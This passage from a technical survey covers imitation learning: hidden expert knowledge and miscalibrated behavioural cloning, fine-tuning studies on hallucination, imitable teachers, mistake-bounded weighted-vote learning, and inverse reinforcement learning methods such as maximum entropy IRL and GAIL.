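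A more powerful model or more demonstrations won't remove this bias. It disappears if the learner can see what the expert knew, as it could if the boxes were made of glass, and it is small if the observations reveal most of that information. Otherwise, an expert who knows the hidden facts can say what to do at each point in the learner's own attempts. This resembles DAgger, but its purpose here is to teach the learner how little its own choices reveal about those facts. Recorded demonstrations can't replace such an expert, because once the learner opens a different box from the one in the recording, the rest of the recording no longer applies. Another recording that begins with that box may come from a game in which the prize was elsewhere. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues described learning from recordings alone as an open problem.

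### Answers without the knowledge behind them

Knowledge that the expert has and the learner lacks can do harm even in a single answer. Suppose a clerk answers customers' emails and knows when every branch of a shop closes, and a model learns to copy her replies without knowing the closing times. If 60 per cent of branches close at six and the rest at five, the best imitation writes "six" in 60 per cent of its replies and "five" in the others. It sounds as certain as the clerk in every reply and won't write "let me check", because she never had to check.

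Gao (2021), in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*, makes this argument in general form. With $z$ for what the expert knows and the learner doesn't, a perfect imitator gives each answer the probability

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question})=\sum_z P(z \mid \text{question})\,P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}, z)$$

Sampling from this distribution is equivalent to guessing $z$ and then answering as confidently as if $z$ were known. The probabilities can be perfectly accurate, as in the shop example, but the customer sees only one firm sentence. Ortega and colleagues recommend this kind of guess in the gambling example because the payout corrects it afterwards, but an email reply has no payout to correct it.

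Gao adds that even if a designer tries to give the model everything the expert knew, the model will fill any remaining gap and give no sign of it. Conversely, a model that knows more than the expert can end up gathering information it doesn't need. The mismatch can also be in skill. A model that is worse than the expert at mental arithmetic will still use a calculator only as often as the expert did.

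Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested what a model does when it lacks the answer. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on multiple-choice questions, making B the answer to half of the unfamiliar questions and C the answer to the other half. On new questions, the model's predictions moved towards an even split between B and C as the questions became less familiar. The model had learned what answers to unfamiliar questions usually looked like and used this to make what Kang and colleagues call an intelligent "blind guess".

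This habit can be useful. When Kang and colleagues trained a model to answer "I don't know" to each unfamiliar trivia question, it gave that answer more often as new questions became less familiar. When they used the same number of "I don't know" labels without matching them to unfamiliar questions, the model's responses no longer depended on familiarity. So a model can learn when to admit ignorance, but only if the demonstrations say "I don't know" where the model doesn't know the answer. An expert who writes honest answers from their own knowledge won't produce such demonstrations.

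Fine-tuning on unknown facts can also damage knowledge that the model already had. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, sorted questions by how reliably Google's PaLM 2 could answer them, then fine-tuned it on an equal mix of known and unknown facts. The model learned the known examples quickly and the unknown ones slowly. It answered 43.0 per cent of test questions correctly if training stopped early, but only 38.8 per cent if training continued until it had memorised all the examples. A model trained only on unknown facts did much worse. Its accuracy on questions that the original model had reliably answered fell from 95.6 per cent with early stopping to 55.8 per cent at the end of training.

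Replacing the unknown answers with "I don't know" raised accuracy to 61.8 per cent on the questions the model chose to answer. But it answered only 58.7 per cent of all the questions, and some of the answers it withheld would have been right, so it gave about 36 correct answers per hundred questions instead of 43.

Gekhman and colleagues thought the damage probably came from learning to give answers without any basis. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the damage in other models, with a drop of about 15 percentage points, but found a different main cause. They taught a model the countries of invented places, some with names that resembled real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others with codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". If learning unknown facts simply trained the model to guess, both kinds should have done equal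 harm. After 10,000 new facts, the model's accuracy on real places fell by 10.3 points with the realistic names and by 2.1 with the codes. After a million, it fell by 39 points with the realistic names and by at most 4 with the codes.

Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts interfere with stored facts about similar things. For example, learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes the model's answer for Milan towards Greece. They reduced the loss from 15 points to about 2 by penalising differences between the model's outputs and those of an earlier copy, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts.

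This doesn't refute Gao's argument, because Kaplan and colleagues count an answer as a hallucination only if the model got the same question right before fine-tuning. Gao, like Kang and colleagues, is concerned with questions the model could never answer. Interference explains why a model forgets something it knew, such as where Milan is, while blind guessing explains why it invents a biography of someone it knows nothing about.

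In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) studied such biographies. They broke each training answer into claims, questioned the original model about each one, and removed those it couldn't recall consistently. They then asked the fine-tuned model for biographies of 500 people. A fact-checking program could confirm 56.2 per cent of its claims, compared with 36.0 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. The model also declined 252 of the requests, compared with 4 after ordinary fine-tuning, and made about half as many confirmed claims.

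A second experiment supports the view that the unknown claims cause the guessing. Becker and colleagues built three training sets with the same questions and the same number of refusals, 302, but different shares of known claims in the other answers. A model trained on known claims alone declined 214 of the 500 biographies. With half the claims unknown it declined 13, and with all of them unknown it declined 4. The 302 examples of refusing had little effect when the other answers asserted things that the model couldn't recall. (The answers also got somewhat shorter as the share of known claims fell, which the experiment did not control for.)

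Gao expects reinforcement learning to discourage unfounded confidence because such confidence loses reward, but this depends on how the reward is set. Kang and colleagues found that the model kept guessing when "I don't know" was penalized as much as a wrong answer, and learned to abstain when there was no penalty for saying it.

### When the learner cannot do what the expert does

A learner may know exactly what the expert did and still be unable to do it. In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gives the example of a person showing a robot how to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95 per cent of the time, in about 3 seconds, and otherwise the pile collapses. The robot can also stack the blocks, but it needs 10 seconds. It can knock them over just as the person does.

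The sensible thing for the robot to do is to stack the blocks slowly. But the person never does that, so by many standards the closest imitation is to fail every time. One such standard is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

If the robot always knocks over the blocks, KL(robot, human) is $\ln(1/0.05)=\ln 20$, or about 3.0, because the person knocks them over with probability 0.05. If the robot has any chance of stacking slowly, the divergence is infinite, because the person never does so and the sum includes a division by zero. Minimising the divergence therefore produces a robot that always knocks over the blocks.

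Behavioural cloning minimises the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(human, robot). Fast successes make up 95 per cent of the demonstrations, but every policy available to the robot gives them a probability of zero. The divergence is therefore infinite for all of these policies, so cloning gives the robot no basis for choosing between failure and slow success. The squared Hellinger distance, which Rohatgi and colleagues used to compare learner and expert, stays finite but also favours failure.

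| What the robot does | KL(robot, human) | KL(human, robot) | Squared Hellinger distance (0 to 1) | Successes per 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails | 3.0 | infinite | 0.78 | 0 |
| Fails 5% of the time, otherwise stacks slowly | infinite | infinite | 0.95 | 95 |
| Always stacks slowly | infinite | infinite | 1.00 | 100 |

Real training software rarely gives anything a probability of exactly zero, so a cloned robot would do something, but what it did would depend on details of the software. It might try to move at human speed and drop the blocks. Christiano concludes that copying a person doesn't guarantee that a machine will do only what the person would do, and that we shouldn't want this guarantee, since it would rule out stacking the blocks slowly. Having the robot maximise something instead, such as a score for the finished tower or a person's rating of its actions, brings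 back the problem of finding a good score.

### Borrowed working habits

Language models can have similar trouble with a stronger model's way of working. In *Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models* (September 2026), Yu, Bi and colleagues gave seven kinds of office and programming task to Qwen3-Coder, a fairly small model. They first improved its harness (the instructions, tools and automatic checks around the model) by trial and error, which raised its average success rate from 29.2 to 78.0 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model, reached 93.6 per cent with the same harness, so it seemed a good teacher.

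Fine-tuning the smaller model on Gemini's successful attempts, mixed with some of its own, lowered its success rate to 63.1 per cent, and it did worse on all seven tasks. With the unimproved harness, the same procedure had raised success from 29.2 to 35.5 per cent.

The smaller model did learn something from its teacher. It used the improved harness's recipes for multi-step calculations in 30.8 per cent of its attempts before fine-tuning and 76.1 per cent afterwards. But planning errors, such as skipping an essential step or repeating steps without making progress, rose from 1.1 to 14.6 per cent of its failures. In one payroll task, the original model calculated the result, checked it once and finished within 20 steps. The fine-tuned model also got the right result, but then looked at the same output 29 times, still hadn't finished after 78 steps, and scored zero.

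Yu and colleagues argue that the model copied the expert's style of planning without being able to carry out such plans, and so no longer suited a harness built around its own habits. This explains the payroll case well, but perhaps not the whole decline. If about 37 per cent of attempts failed and 14.6 per cent of those failures were planning errors, planning errors affected only about 5 per cent of attempts, whereas the success rate fell by 15 percentage points.

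Yu and colleagues avoided the damage by finding the step where each of the smaller model's own failed attempts went wrong and having the expert rewrite only that step. Success rose from 78.0 to 79.7 per cent, and planning errors stayed rare. That gain is small enough that it could be chance, but the difference between 79.7 and 63.1 per cent is too large to be explained that way.

### Teachers that are easier to copy

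The expert can also adapt to the learner. In *Learning from an Imitable Teacher*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this for a robotics competition in November 2026. Their teacher was a program that could read the exact position of every object in a simulator. The learner received only a camera image and the positions of the robot's joints, and it had no memory. It carried out eight actions before receiving new input.

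The learner often failed even though the teacher almost always succeeded. The team call a teacher "imitable" if it acts the same way in situations that the learner can't tell apart and leaves enough room for error that the learner's less precise movements still work. They traced the failures they studied to breaches of these conditions and changed the teacher to meet them.

The teacher sometimes paused for up to 25 steps, and the learner got stuck in these pauses, like the robots that copied people's pauses. One version of the learner failed all 240 attempts at inserting a letter-shaped peg into its slot, usually because it held the peg in place until time ran out. Action chunking didn't help, because the learner carried out only eight actions at a time and the pauses were longer than that. The team shortened the pauses to at most three steps.

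Another problem was causal confusion. The teacher always started 4 centimetres above the switch it was pressing, so the learner learned to move down 4 centimetres instead of pushing until it reached the switch. If the learner started about a centimetre too high, it stopped about a centimetre short. Varying the starting height made the learner use the camera image to judge how far to push.

Like ALVINN's driver, the teacher never showed how to recover from the learner's mistakes. It always gripped the peg exactly at the intended point, while the learner was often a few millimetres off. The team had the teacher grip the peg off-centre on purpose and demonstrate recoveries, and they let the teacher take over when the learner got into trouble.

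On the peg task, the official score, which averages performance across changes in lighting, camera position and instructions, rose from 0.44 to 0.82 and then to 0.88. The learner's network stayed the same, but the number of training episodes more than doubled, from 4,067 to 9,674, and the team made several changes at once. More data can't explain all of the improvement, because in the team's own tests one improved version, trained on 6 per cent fewer episodes than its predecessor, succeeded in 61 of 80 attempts, compared with 34 for the predecessor.

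## Learning correct answers without being told of mistakes

A learner that answers questions only has to be right, which can be much easier than copying the expert when a question has many right answers. Joshi and colleagues built their model of the unmarked quiz around this difference. They proved that a learner can make only a small number of mistakes without ever finding out when it makes one. Their method differs from behavioural cloning, which can fail badly on the same task.

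### The model

As before, the learner answers each question before it sees the expert's answer. The questions can come in any order, and the expert can pick any of the correct answers, even the least informative one.

The learner starts with a list of candidate standards, which are possible reward functions for the task. For the quiz, two candidates would be "any prime number in the range" and "any odd number in the range". One candidate is the true standard, but the learner doesn't know which.

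The log-loss guarantees for cloning assume instead that the expert's policy is among the learner's candidates. Joshi and colleagues regard this as a strong assumption, because it means modelling how particular students write their solutions and not just what makes a solution correct. If the expert is always right, their own assumption is weaker, because any list of candidate policies can be turned into a list of standards that is at most as long. Each policy defines a standard that counts an answer as correct if the policy would ever give it. Turning standards into policies can make the list enormously longer. If a single standard allows two answers to each of 1,000 questions, an expert who always answers the same question in the same way could be following any of $2^{1000}$ policies.

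### Why maximum likelihood can fail

Cloning picks the policy that gives the demonstrations the highest probability, a method called maximum likelihood. Joshi and colleagues show with a small example that this can fail. Every question has two possible answers, 0 and 1. Under a strict standard only 0 is correct, while under a lenient one both are. The strict standard is the true one, so the expert always answers 0. Since 0 is also correct under the lenient standard, every demonstration fits that standard too, and no amount of data will rule it out.

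Suppose the learner considers every policy that always gives correct answers under one of the two standards. On questions it has already seen, maximum likelihood makes it repeat the expert's 0. On new questions, the demonstrations have the same probability whatever the policy does, so a policy that answers 1 to every new question scores as well as one that answers 0. If nearly all the questions in use are new, the learner may be wrong nearly every time. (A real neural network would probably go on answering 0, but that would be due to how networks generalise and not to maximum likelihood.)

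Allowing only one policy per standard, which picks uniformly at random among the answers the standard accepts, solves the example but fails in other cases. It solves the example because the strict policy gives each demonstration a probability of 1, while the lenient one gives it 1/2. But suppose that, for a single question, the true standard accepts 101 answers, a false one accepts 100, and the expert always gives the only answer they share. Each demonstration then has a probability of 1/101 under the true standard and 1/100 under the false one. Maximum likelihood therefore favours the false standard, more strongly with each demonstration, and the learner is right only one time in a hundred.

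Likelihood is a problem in both cases because it depends on which correct answer the expert chooses. That choice may reflect only habit, and the learner doesn't need to predict it.

### A weighted vote

A learner can instead choose its answers by vote. It keeps every standard that accepts all the demonstrations so far, and gives the answer that most of these standards accept. In the example with 0 and 1, two standards accept 0 and only one accepts 1, so the learner always answers 0. This is correct every time, although the learner never finds out that the lenient standard is false.

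A learner that follows a simple majority can learn very slowly, though. Suppose the list has 1,024 standards. On every question, all the remaining standards except the true one accept answer A, and all except two false ones accept answer B. The learner gives A, which is more popular but wrong. The expert then shows B, which eliminates only two standards. This can happen 511 times before the list is short enough for the learner to answer correctly.

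Joshi and colleagues fix this by giving each standard a weight, which starts at 1. The learner gives the answer with the greatest total weight behind it. After seeing the expert's answer, it updates each weight:

- If the standard rejects the expert's answer, its weight drops to zero.
- If the standard accepts both answers, its weight stays the same.
- If the standard accepts the expert's answer but rejects the learner's, its weight doubles.

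Suppose the quiz asks for "a suitable number between 20 and 30", and the learner has four ideas about what "suitable" means. The answers 27 and 29 tie with three votes each. The learner picks 27, and the expert shows 29.

| Standard | Accepts 27 (learner) | Accepts 29 (expert) | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime | no | yes | 1 | 2 |
| Odd | yes | yes | 1 | 1 |
| In the upper half of the range | yes | yes | 1 | 1 |
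| Multiple of three | yes | no | 1 | 0 |

The next question asks for a suitable number between 30 and 40. The learner answers 37, because it meets all three remaining standards. If the expert then shows 31, that rules out "in the upper half of the range". From then on, any prime has a total weight of 3 and any other odd number has a weight of 1, so the learner always names a prime. It still can't tell whether the true standard is "prime" or "odd", but it no longer needs to, because its answers meet both.

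The doubling looks reckless, since the learner has no idea whether its answer was wrong. If 27 had been a correct answer, it would have doubled the weight of a false standard. The proof shows why this does no lasting harm. In any round, let $B$ be the total weight of the standards that accept both answers, $E$ the weight of those that accept only the expert's, $L$ the weight of those that accept only the learner's, and $N$ the weight of those that accept neither. The update changes the total weight from $B+E+L+N$ to $B+2E$. The learner chose the answer with the most weight behind it, so $B+L \ge B+E$, and therefore $L \ge E$. It follows that

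$$B+2E\ \le\ B+E+L\ \le\ B+E+L+N$$

The total weight therefore never rises above its starting value, which is the number of standards on the list, $|\mathcal R|$. Meanwhile, the true standard always accepts the expert's answer, so it never drops out, and its weight doubles whenever the learner makes a mistake. After $M$ mistakes it has a weight of at least $2^M$, and one standard can't weigh more than the whole list. This gives

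$$2^M \le |\mathcal R| \qquad\text{and so}\qquad M \le \log_2 |\mathcal R|$$

With 1,024 standards, the learner makes at most 10 mistakes, however many questions it answers. The weighted vote makes at most two mistakes on the sequence of questions where the simple majority could make 511.

The bound limits the number of mistakes but not when they happen. *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold, 2026) applies the weighted vote to a learner that has to produce new sentences in an unknown language while it sees examples of that language. Suppose two candidate languages have exactly a million sentences in common, and the examples begin with those. If the learner also keeps to the shared sentences, it makes no mistake until they run out. It then has to guess between the languages, and may be wrong once. A long run of correct answers therefore doesn't prove that the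 learner has identified the right language. A bound of ten mistakes may be reassuring for a quiz, but it is much less so for a task in which one mistake could be irreparable.

### The list of standards

The guarantee requires the true standard to be on a finite list that the learner has from the start. The list can be very long, because the bound on mistakes grows only with the logarithm of its length. A scoring network with 100 parameters of 32 bits each can represent at most $2^{3200}$ standards, so the learner would make at most 3,200 mistakes. But a direct implementation would have to store and update a weight for each standard, which is impossible even for this small network, and language models have billions of parameters. Joshi and colleagues hope that simplified versions will be practical, but leave open whether these would do better than ordinary fine-tuning.

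Kleinberg and colleagues extend the method to infinite lists. Standards earlier on the list start with more weight, and the learner considers more of them as it goes along. The number of mistakes then grows with the logarithm of the true standard's position. If the $i$-th standard starts with a weight of $1/i^2$ and the number of standards considered doubles with each question, their formula gives a maximum of 29 mistakes when the true standard is the thousandth on the list and 59 when it is the millionth. The learner gives up a guarantee of how soon its last mistake comes, which earlier algorithms for generating sentences from an infinite list of languages provide. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that any algorithm with that guarantee must make a number of mistakes that grows in proportion to the true standard's position. For finite lists, one algorithm can both keep mistakes few and guarantee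 how soon the last one comes.

The vote is meant to find answers that are acceptable under many standards at once, not to recover the true standard, as inverse reinforcement learning tries to do. Joshi and colleagues illustrate how different these goals can be with a case in which every answer to every question is correct. A learner that knows this can answer correctly without any demonstrations, but no number of them would let it predict which answer a particular expert will give to a new question.

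### Experts who make mistakes

A single wrong demonstration can ruin the weighted vote, because it may permanently reduce the true standard's weight to zero. Joshi and colleagues therefore use gentler updates for imperfect experts. They multiply a standard's weight by $1-\gamma$ if it rejects the expert's answer and by $1+\gamma$ if it rejects the learner's. With $\gamma = 0.1$, a standard loses a tenth of its weight when it rejects the expert's answer. Setting $\gamma = 1$ gives the original rule.

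They also turn the vote into a fixed policy that needs no further demonstrations. The learner goes through its $n$ demonstrations once and records how it would have answered any question at each stage. To answer a new question, it picks one of these stages at random and answers as it would have then. This works because few stages can be bad. If the learner made at most 10 mistakes on 1,000 questions, a stage picked at random should be wrong about 1 per cent of the time or less, if the new questions come from the same source as the old ones.

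The resulting policy falls short of the expert by an amount of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\Delta\,\log|\mathcal R|}{n}}+\frac{\log|\mathcal R|}{n}$$

where $\Delta$ measures how far the expert falls short of the best possible performance. For a perfect expert, $\Delta$ is zero, only the second term remains, and twice as many demonstrations halve the shortfall. For an imperfect one, the first term eventually dominates, and halving the shortfall takes four times as many.

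Chakraborty and Ma (2026), in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, prove that the slower rate is unavoidable for a learner that gives one answer per question. For example, an expert might answer a question with two possible answers correctly 52 per cent of the time. To get within one percentage point of the expert, the learner has to find out which answer the expert gives slightly more often, which takes thousands of demonstrations.

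A learner that may give two answers, with only the better one counting, avoids the problem because it can give both. Chakraborty and Ma show that this holds in general. With one answer per question, reducing the shortfall to a tenth of its size can take a hundred times as many demonstrations, but with two or more answers it takes only about ten times as many, even if the expert is bad. Extra answers also help when the expert is perfect. Joshi and colleagues prove that a learner with $k$ answers per question needs to fail on at most $\log_{k+1}|\mathcal R|$ questions, so for $|\mathcal R| = 1{,}024$ standards, giving three answers instead of one reduces the limit from 10 questions to 5.

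Someone still has to recognise the better answer. This is easy if the answers are programs that come with tests or proofs that a computer can check, but with a medical question, the patient is left to make the judgement that the learner can't.

### What feedback is worth

*Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David, 2026) compares learners that receive different amounts of information after each answer. One sees a single correct answer, as in the quiz. Another also learns whether its own answer was correct. A third sees every correct answer.

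If the true standard is on a finite list $\mathcal R$, a learner can limit its mistakes to $\log_2|\mathcal R|$, even if it is never told about them. Learners that get more information can do better on some lists. The extra information doesn't help when each question has only one correct answer, because a learner that sees that answer can already tell whether it was right.

The differences are much larger when the true standard is not on the list. In this case, Pour and colleagues count how many more mistakes the learner makes than the best standard on the list. A standard is mistaken about a question unless it accepts exactly the correct answers. For a list of just three standards, they obtain the following results over $T$ questions.

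| What the learner sees after each answer | Extra mistakes, on average |
|---|---|
| One correct answer | at least $T/9$ |
| One correct answer, and whether its own was correct | at most of order $\sqrt{T\log T}$ |
| Every correct answer | at most 1.6 |

In one example, every round has the same question, with possible answers 1, 2 and 3. Each standard accepts a different pair of answers. The correct answers change from round to round, so no standard is right in every round. The expert always answers correctly and gives each of the three answers equally often, in random order.

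Any learner must give at least one of the three answers a third of the time or more. Suppose it gives 1 that often, and suppose 2 and 3 are both correct whenever the expert gives either of them, while 1 is correct only when the expert gives 1. The standard that accepts 2 and 3 is then mistaken in a third of the rounds, while the learner is wrong in at least four-ninths. A learner told of its mistakes would soon notice that 1 is usually wrong. Without that information, it has no reason to avoid 1 rather than 2 or 3, because the demonstrations would look the same if 2 or 3 were the bad choice.

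This is consistent with the result for imperfect experts, where the list contained the true standard even though the expert could be wrong. Here the expert is always right, but the list lacks the true standard. A learner that is never told of its mistakes can cope with some bad demonstrations, but it may have no way to discover that every standard on its list is wrong. This is a serious limitation because nobody can be sure that a list of standards for good essays or good medical advice includes the true one.

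An infinite list of standards may not be enough, even if it includes the true one. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where the possible answers are again 1, 2 and 3. Under one standard, 2 and 3 are correct on every question. Under each of the others, 1 is correct on every question, along with either 2 or 3 in a pattern that varies by standard. A learner that can check a single answer only has to try 1. If 1 is right, it can keep answering 1, and if 1 is wrong, it can always answer 2.

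A learner that has only demonstrations may never reach that point. If the expert never answers 1, the learner sees only 2s and 3s, which fit both possibilities. It may then be wrong every time if it answers 1, and on half of all new questions if it guesses between 2 and 3. Ranking the standards, as Kleinberg and colleagues do, gives a separate limit for each standard but no single limit for all of them.

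Hanneke and colleagues also work out when demonstrations are enough. An answer that is correct under several standards doesn't help the learner tell them apart, because an expert could give it under any of them. The learner must therefore be able to find answers that satisfy several standards at once. When no question has more than $\ell$ correct answers, checking this for groups of up to $\ell+1$ standards is enough.

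Even then, the learner may need very many demonstrations. For some infinite lists, the number needed to reach an error rate of $\varepsilon$ grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^{\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the number of correct answers per question. For a learner that sees every correct answer or can check its own answers, it grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon$. With three correct answers per question, cutting the error rate tenfold would take about a thousand times as many demonstrations, but only about ten times as many examples if each one showed every correct answer. These are worst cases, and other lists of similar complexity need far fewer demonstrations.

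Demonstrated answers to a question can reveal at most the complete set of correct answers, however many are collected, so these results also indicate how much a designer could gain by collecting several answers to each question. In the example with the answers 1, 2 and 3, two different correct answers to the same question would make up the complete set, because no standard accepts more than two. But asking the same expert twice would reveal nothing new if that expert never gives the answer 1 and always answers the same question in the same way, so a second expert with different habits would be more useful.

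## Inferring the expert's goal by inverse reinforcement learning

Unlike the weighted vote, inverse reinforcement learning is meant to recover the expert's own standard. A learner with this standard could score behaviour the expert never showed, including its own, just as the city-driving robot could apply its preference for fast roads to unfamiliar streets. Recovering the standard is difficult because very different standards can explain the same behaviour.

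Ng and Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for the best policy. They started instead from a policy that they assumed to be the best, worked out the whole set of reward functions under which it would be the best, and gave three algorithms for extracting a reward from behaviour.

Whether the inferred reward has to be the true one depends on its use. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an imitator can use any reward that makes it behave like the expert, but learning what a person wants requires the true one. A learner also needs the true reward to judge unfamiliar behaviour.

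### Matching the expert's averages

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) remark that they can drive competently but couldn't write down a reward function for driving well. They could list what matters, such as collisions, speed and keeping to the middle lane. They give the learner such a list of features, $\phi(s)$ for situation $s$, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum, $w \cdot \phi(s)$, with unknown weights $w$. The learner also needs demonstrations, a model or simulator of the environment, and a reinforcement learning algorithm.

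With this assumption, the value of a policy depends only on its average feature totals:

$$V(\pi) = w\cdot\mu(\pi), \qquad \mu(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\phi(s_t)\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later steps count for less. If the learner collides as often as the expert and spends as much time in the middle lane, it earns the same reward whatever the weights on those two features are. The algorithm therefore tries to match the expert's totals, $\mu_E$:

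1. Start with any policy and measure its feature totals.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is at most $\varepsilon$.
4. Otherwise, train a policy to maximise the reward with these weights, measure its totals, and return to step 2.

The algorithm returns all the policies it has found. A person can pick a good one, or the learner can choose one at random at the start of each attempt, with probabilities that bring its average totals within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's. Its value is then within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's for any weights of length at most 1, because

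$$|w\cdot\mu(\hat\pi)-w\cdot\mu_E|\ \le\ \|w\|\,\|\mu(\hat\pi)-\mu_E\|\ \le\ \varepsilon$$

The numbers of rounds and demonstrations grow only slightly faster than the number of features. If the true reward isn't quite a weighted sum of the features, the loss grows in proportion to the discrepancy. But Abbeel and Ng stress that the algorithm doesn't necessarily recover the expert's reward. It uses the weights to match the totals, and the guarantee comes from that match.

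### Maximum entropy

Many mixtures of policies can have the same feature totals as the expert, and a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, deal with this by choosing, from all the probability distributions over paths that match the expert's totals, the one with the highest entropy. This is the distribution that shows no preference between paths beyond what the match requires. When each action has a certain outcome, the probability of a path $\zeta$ is

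$$P(\zeta\mid\theta)=\frac{e^{\theta\cdot f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)}$$

where $f_\zeta$ holds the path's feature totals, $\theta$ holds the reward weights, and $Z(\theta)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Two paths with the same reward are equally likely, and a path worth one point more is about 2.7 times as likely. The method can therefore cope with an expert who sometimes takes a poor route.

Training looks for the weights that make the demonstrated paths most probable. The direction in which to change them is the expert's average totals minus the model's:

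$$\nabla L(\theta)=\tilde f-\sum_\zeta P(\zeta\mid\theta)\,f_\zeta$$

If the expert's routes contain six miles of motorway on average and the model predicts four, training raises the weight on motorways. Training stops when the predicted averages match the expert's. The weights all end at zero only if the expert's averages match those of someone choosing paths at random.

Ziebart and colleagues tried this on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered more than 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. They described each route by 22 quantities, such as miles on each type of road and number of hard left turns. Each destination poses a slightly different planning problem, but they used one set of weights for all of them. They trained the model on a fifth of the usable trips and tested it on the other 7,403. The predicted route covered at least 90 per cent of the actual one in 53.0 per cent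 of trips, compared with 43.1 per cent for a method that always predicted the fastest route. So the inferred preferences carried over to new trips, although the model still fell short of 90 per cent coverage on nearly half of them.

The method takes demonstrations, features and a map of where each action leads, and returns reward weights and a probability for every path. Nobody has to drive while it learns, because it can calculate from the map how often a driver with a given set of weights would take each road. If actions have random outcomes, the method also needs their probabilities, and it relies on the approximation that this randomness has little effect on the expert's choices.

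### Learning to pass for the expert

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, ask why a learner that only wants to act like the expert should infer a reward first. Their method trains a policy directly, with no list of features and no map. It uses a second network, the discriminator, which looks at a situation and an action and estimates the probability $D(s,a)$ that they came from the learner and not from the expert. Training alternates between the two networks. The learner acts in the environment, the discriminator practises telling its behaviour from the demonstrations, and the learner then shifts towards behaviour that the discriminator takes for the expert's. Leaving out an optional term that encourages randomness, the objective is

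$$\min_{\pi}\max_{D}\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\pi}\left[\ln D(s,a)\right]+\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\pi_E}\left[\ln\left(1-D(s,a)\right)\right]$$

Ho and Ermon compared their method with behavioural cloning on nine simulated control tasks. On the hardest, controlling a humanoid body, their method matched the expert with every number of demonstrations they tried, while cloning never exceeded 60 per cent of the expert's performance. With their method, the learner practises in the situations its own mistakes lead to, so it can learn to return to what the expert does. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations on one of the easier tasks, reaching for a target.

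The learner needed fewer demonstrations but a lot of practice, about as many steps in the simulator as ordinary reinforcement learning had needed to train the expert from the true reward.

| Method | Takes in, besides demonstrations | Returns | Must the learner practise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature matching | Features, and a model or simulator | Several policies, or a mixture of them | Yes, in the model or simulator, after each change of weights |
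| Maximum entropy | Features, and where each action leads | Reward weights and a probability for each path | No |
| Adversarial imitation | An environment or simulator | One policy | Yes, at length |

Some versions of inverse reinforcement learning, which Sun and van der Schaar call "offline", work from recordings alone, but they can't explore behaviour that the recordings lack.

Adversarial imitation doesn't leave the learner with a standard for judging its own work. If training succeeds completely, the learner's behaviour is indistinguishable from the expert's, and the discriminator can do no better than output one half for every input. Until then, the discriminator's score measures resemblance to the expert, not quality.

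The weights in feature matching have a similar weakness, because the algorithm chooses them each round to separate the expert from the learner's attempts so far. In Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Christiano describes a video game in which the human expert sometimes collects a star, which the learner can't learn to do. Suppose both average 800 points a game, and the human also collects a star in every second game. Points no longer distinguish the two, so all the weight goes to the star and none to the points. A learner trained with these weights may score very few points, even though it could score as many as the human.

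The guarantee for feature matching doesn't cover this case, because it assumes the learner can maximise any weighted sum of the features as well as the expert can. The final mixture might still favour the attempts that earned points, since their totals are closer to the expert's. But the inferred reward would be useless for judging how well anyone plays.

Christiano's remedy is for the human to inspect the score and then give new demonstrations, playing as well as possible without the tell-tale behaviour, which here means leaving the stars alone. This is harder when people and machines generally move through the game differently. For that case, he suggests that the human could direct a machine-controlled character with commands such as "move to point X".

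### Many rewards for one behaviour

Even when the learner can do everything the expert does, the demonstrations may not reveal the expert's reward. Suppose that in a house with three rooms, the expert can go from the hall to the kitchen or the cellar, and from either of these only back to the hall. The expert always chooses the kitchen. The true reward is 1 for entering the kitchen and 0 for everything else, and the discount factor is one half, so a reward on the way back counts half as much as one on the way out.

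| Move | True reward | Constant reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall to kitchen | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Kitchen to hall | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Hall to cellar | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Cellar to hall | 0 | 5 | −4 |
| **Round trip to the kitchen** | **1** | **7.5** | **1** |
| **Round trip to the cellar** | **0** | **7.5** | **0** |

Under the constant reward, everything the expert could do is equally good, so going to the kitchen is optimal. If the learner requires only that the expert's behaviour be optimal, the constant reward meets the requirement.

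The last column comes from potential shaping, which gives each situation an arbitrary number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and changes the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ to

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

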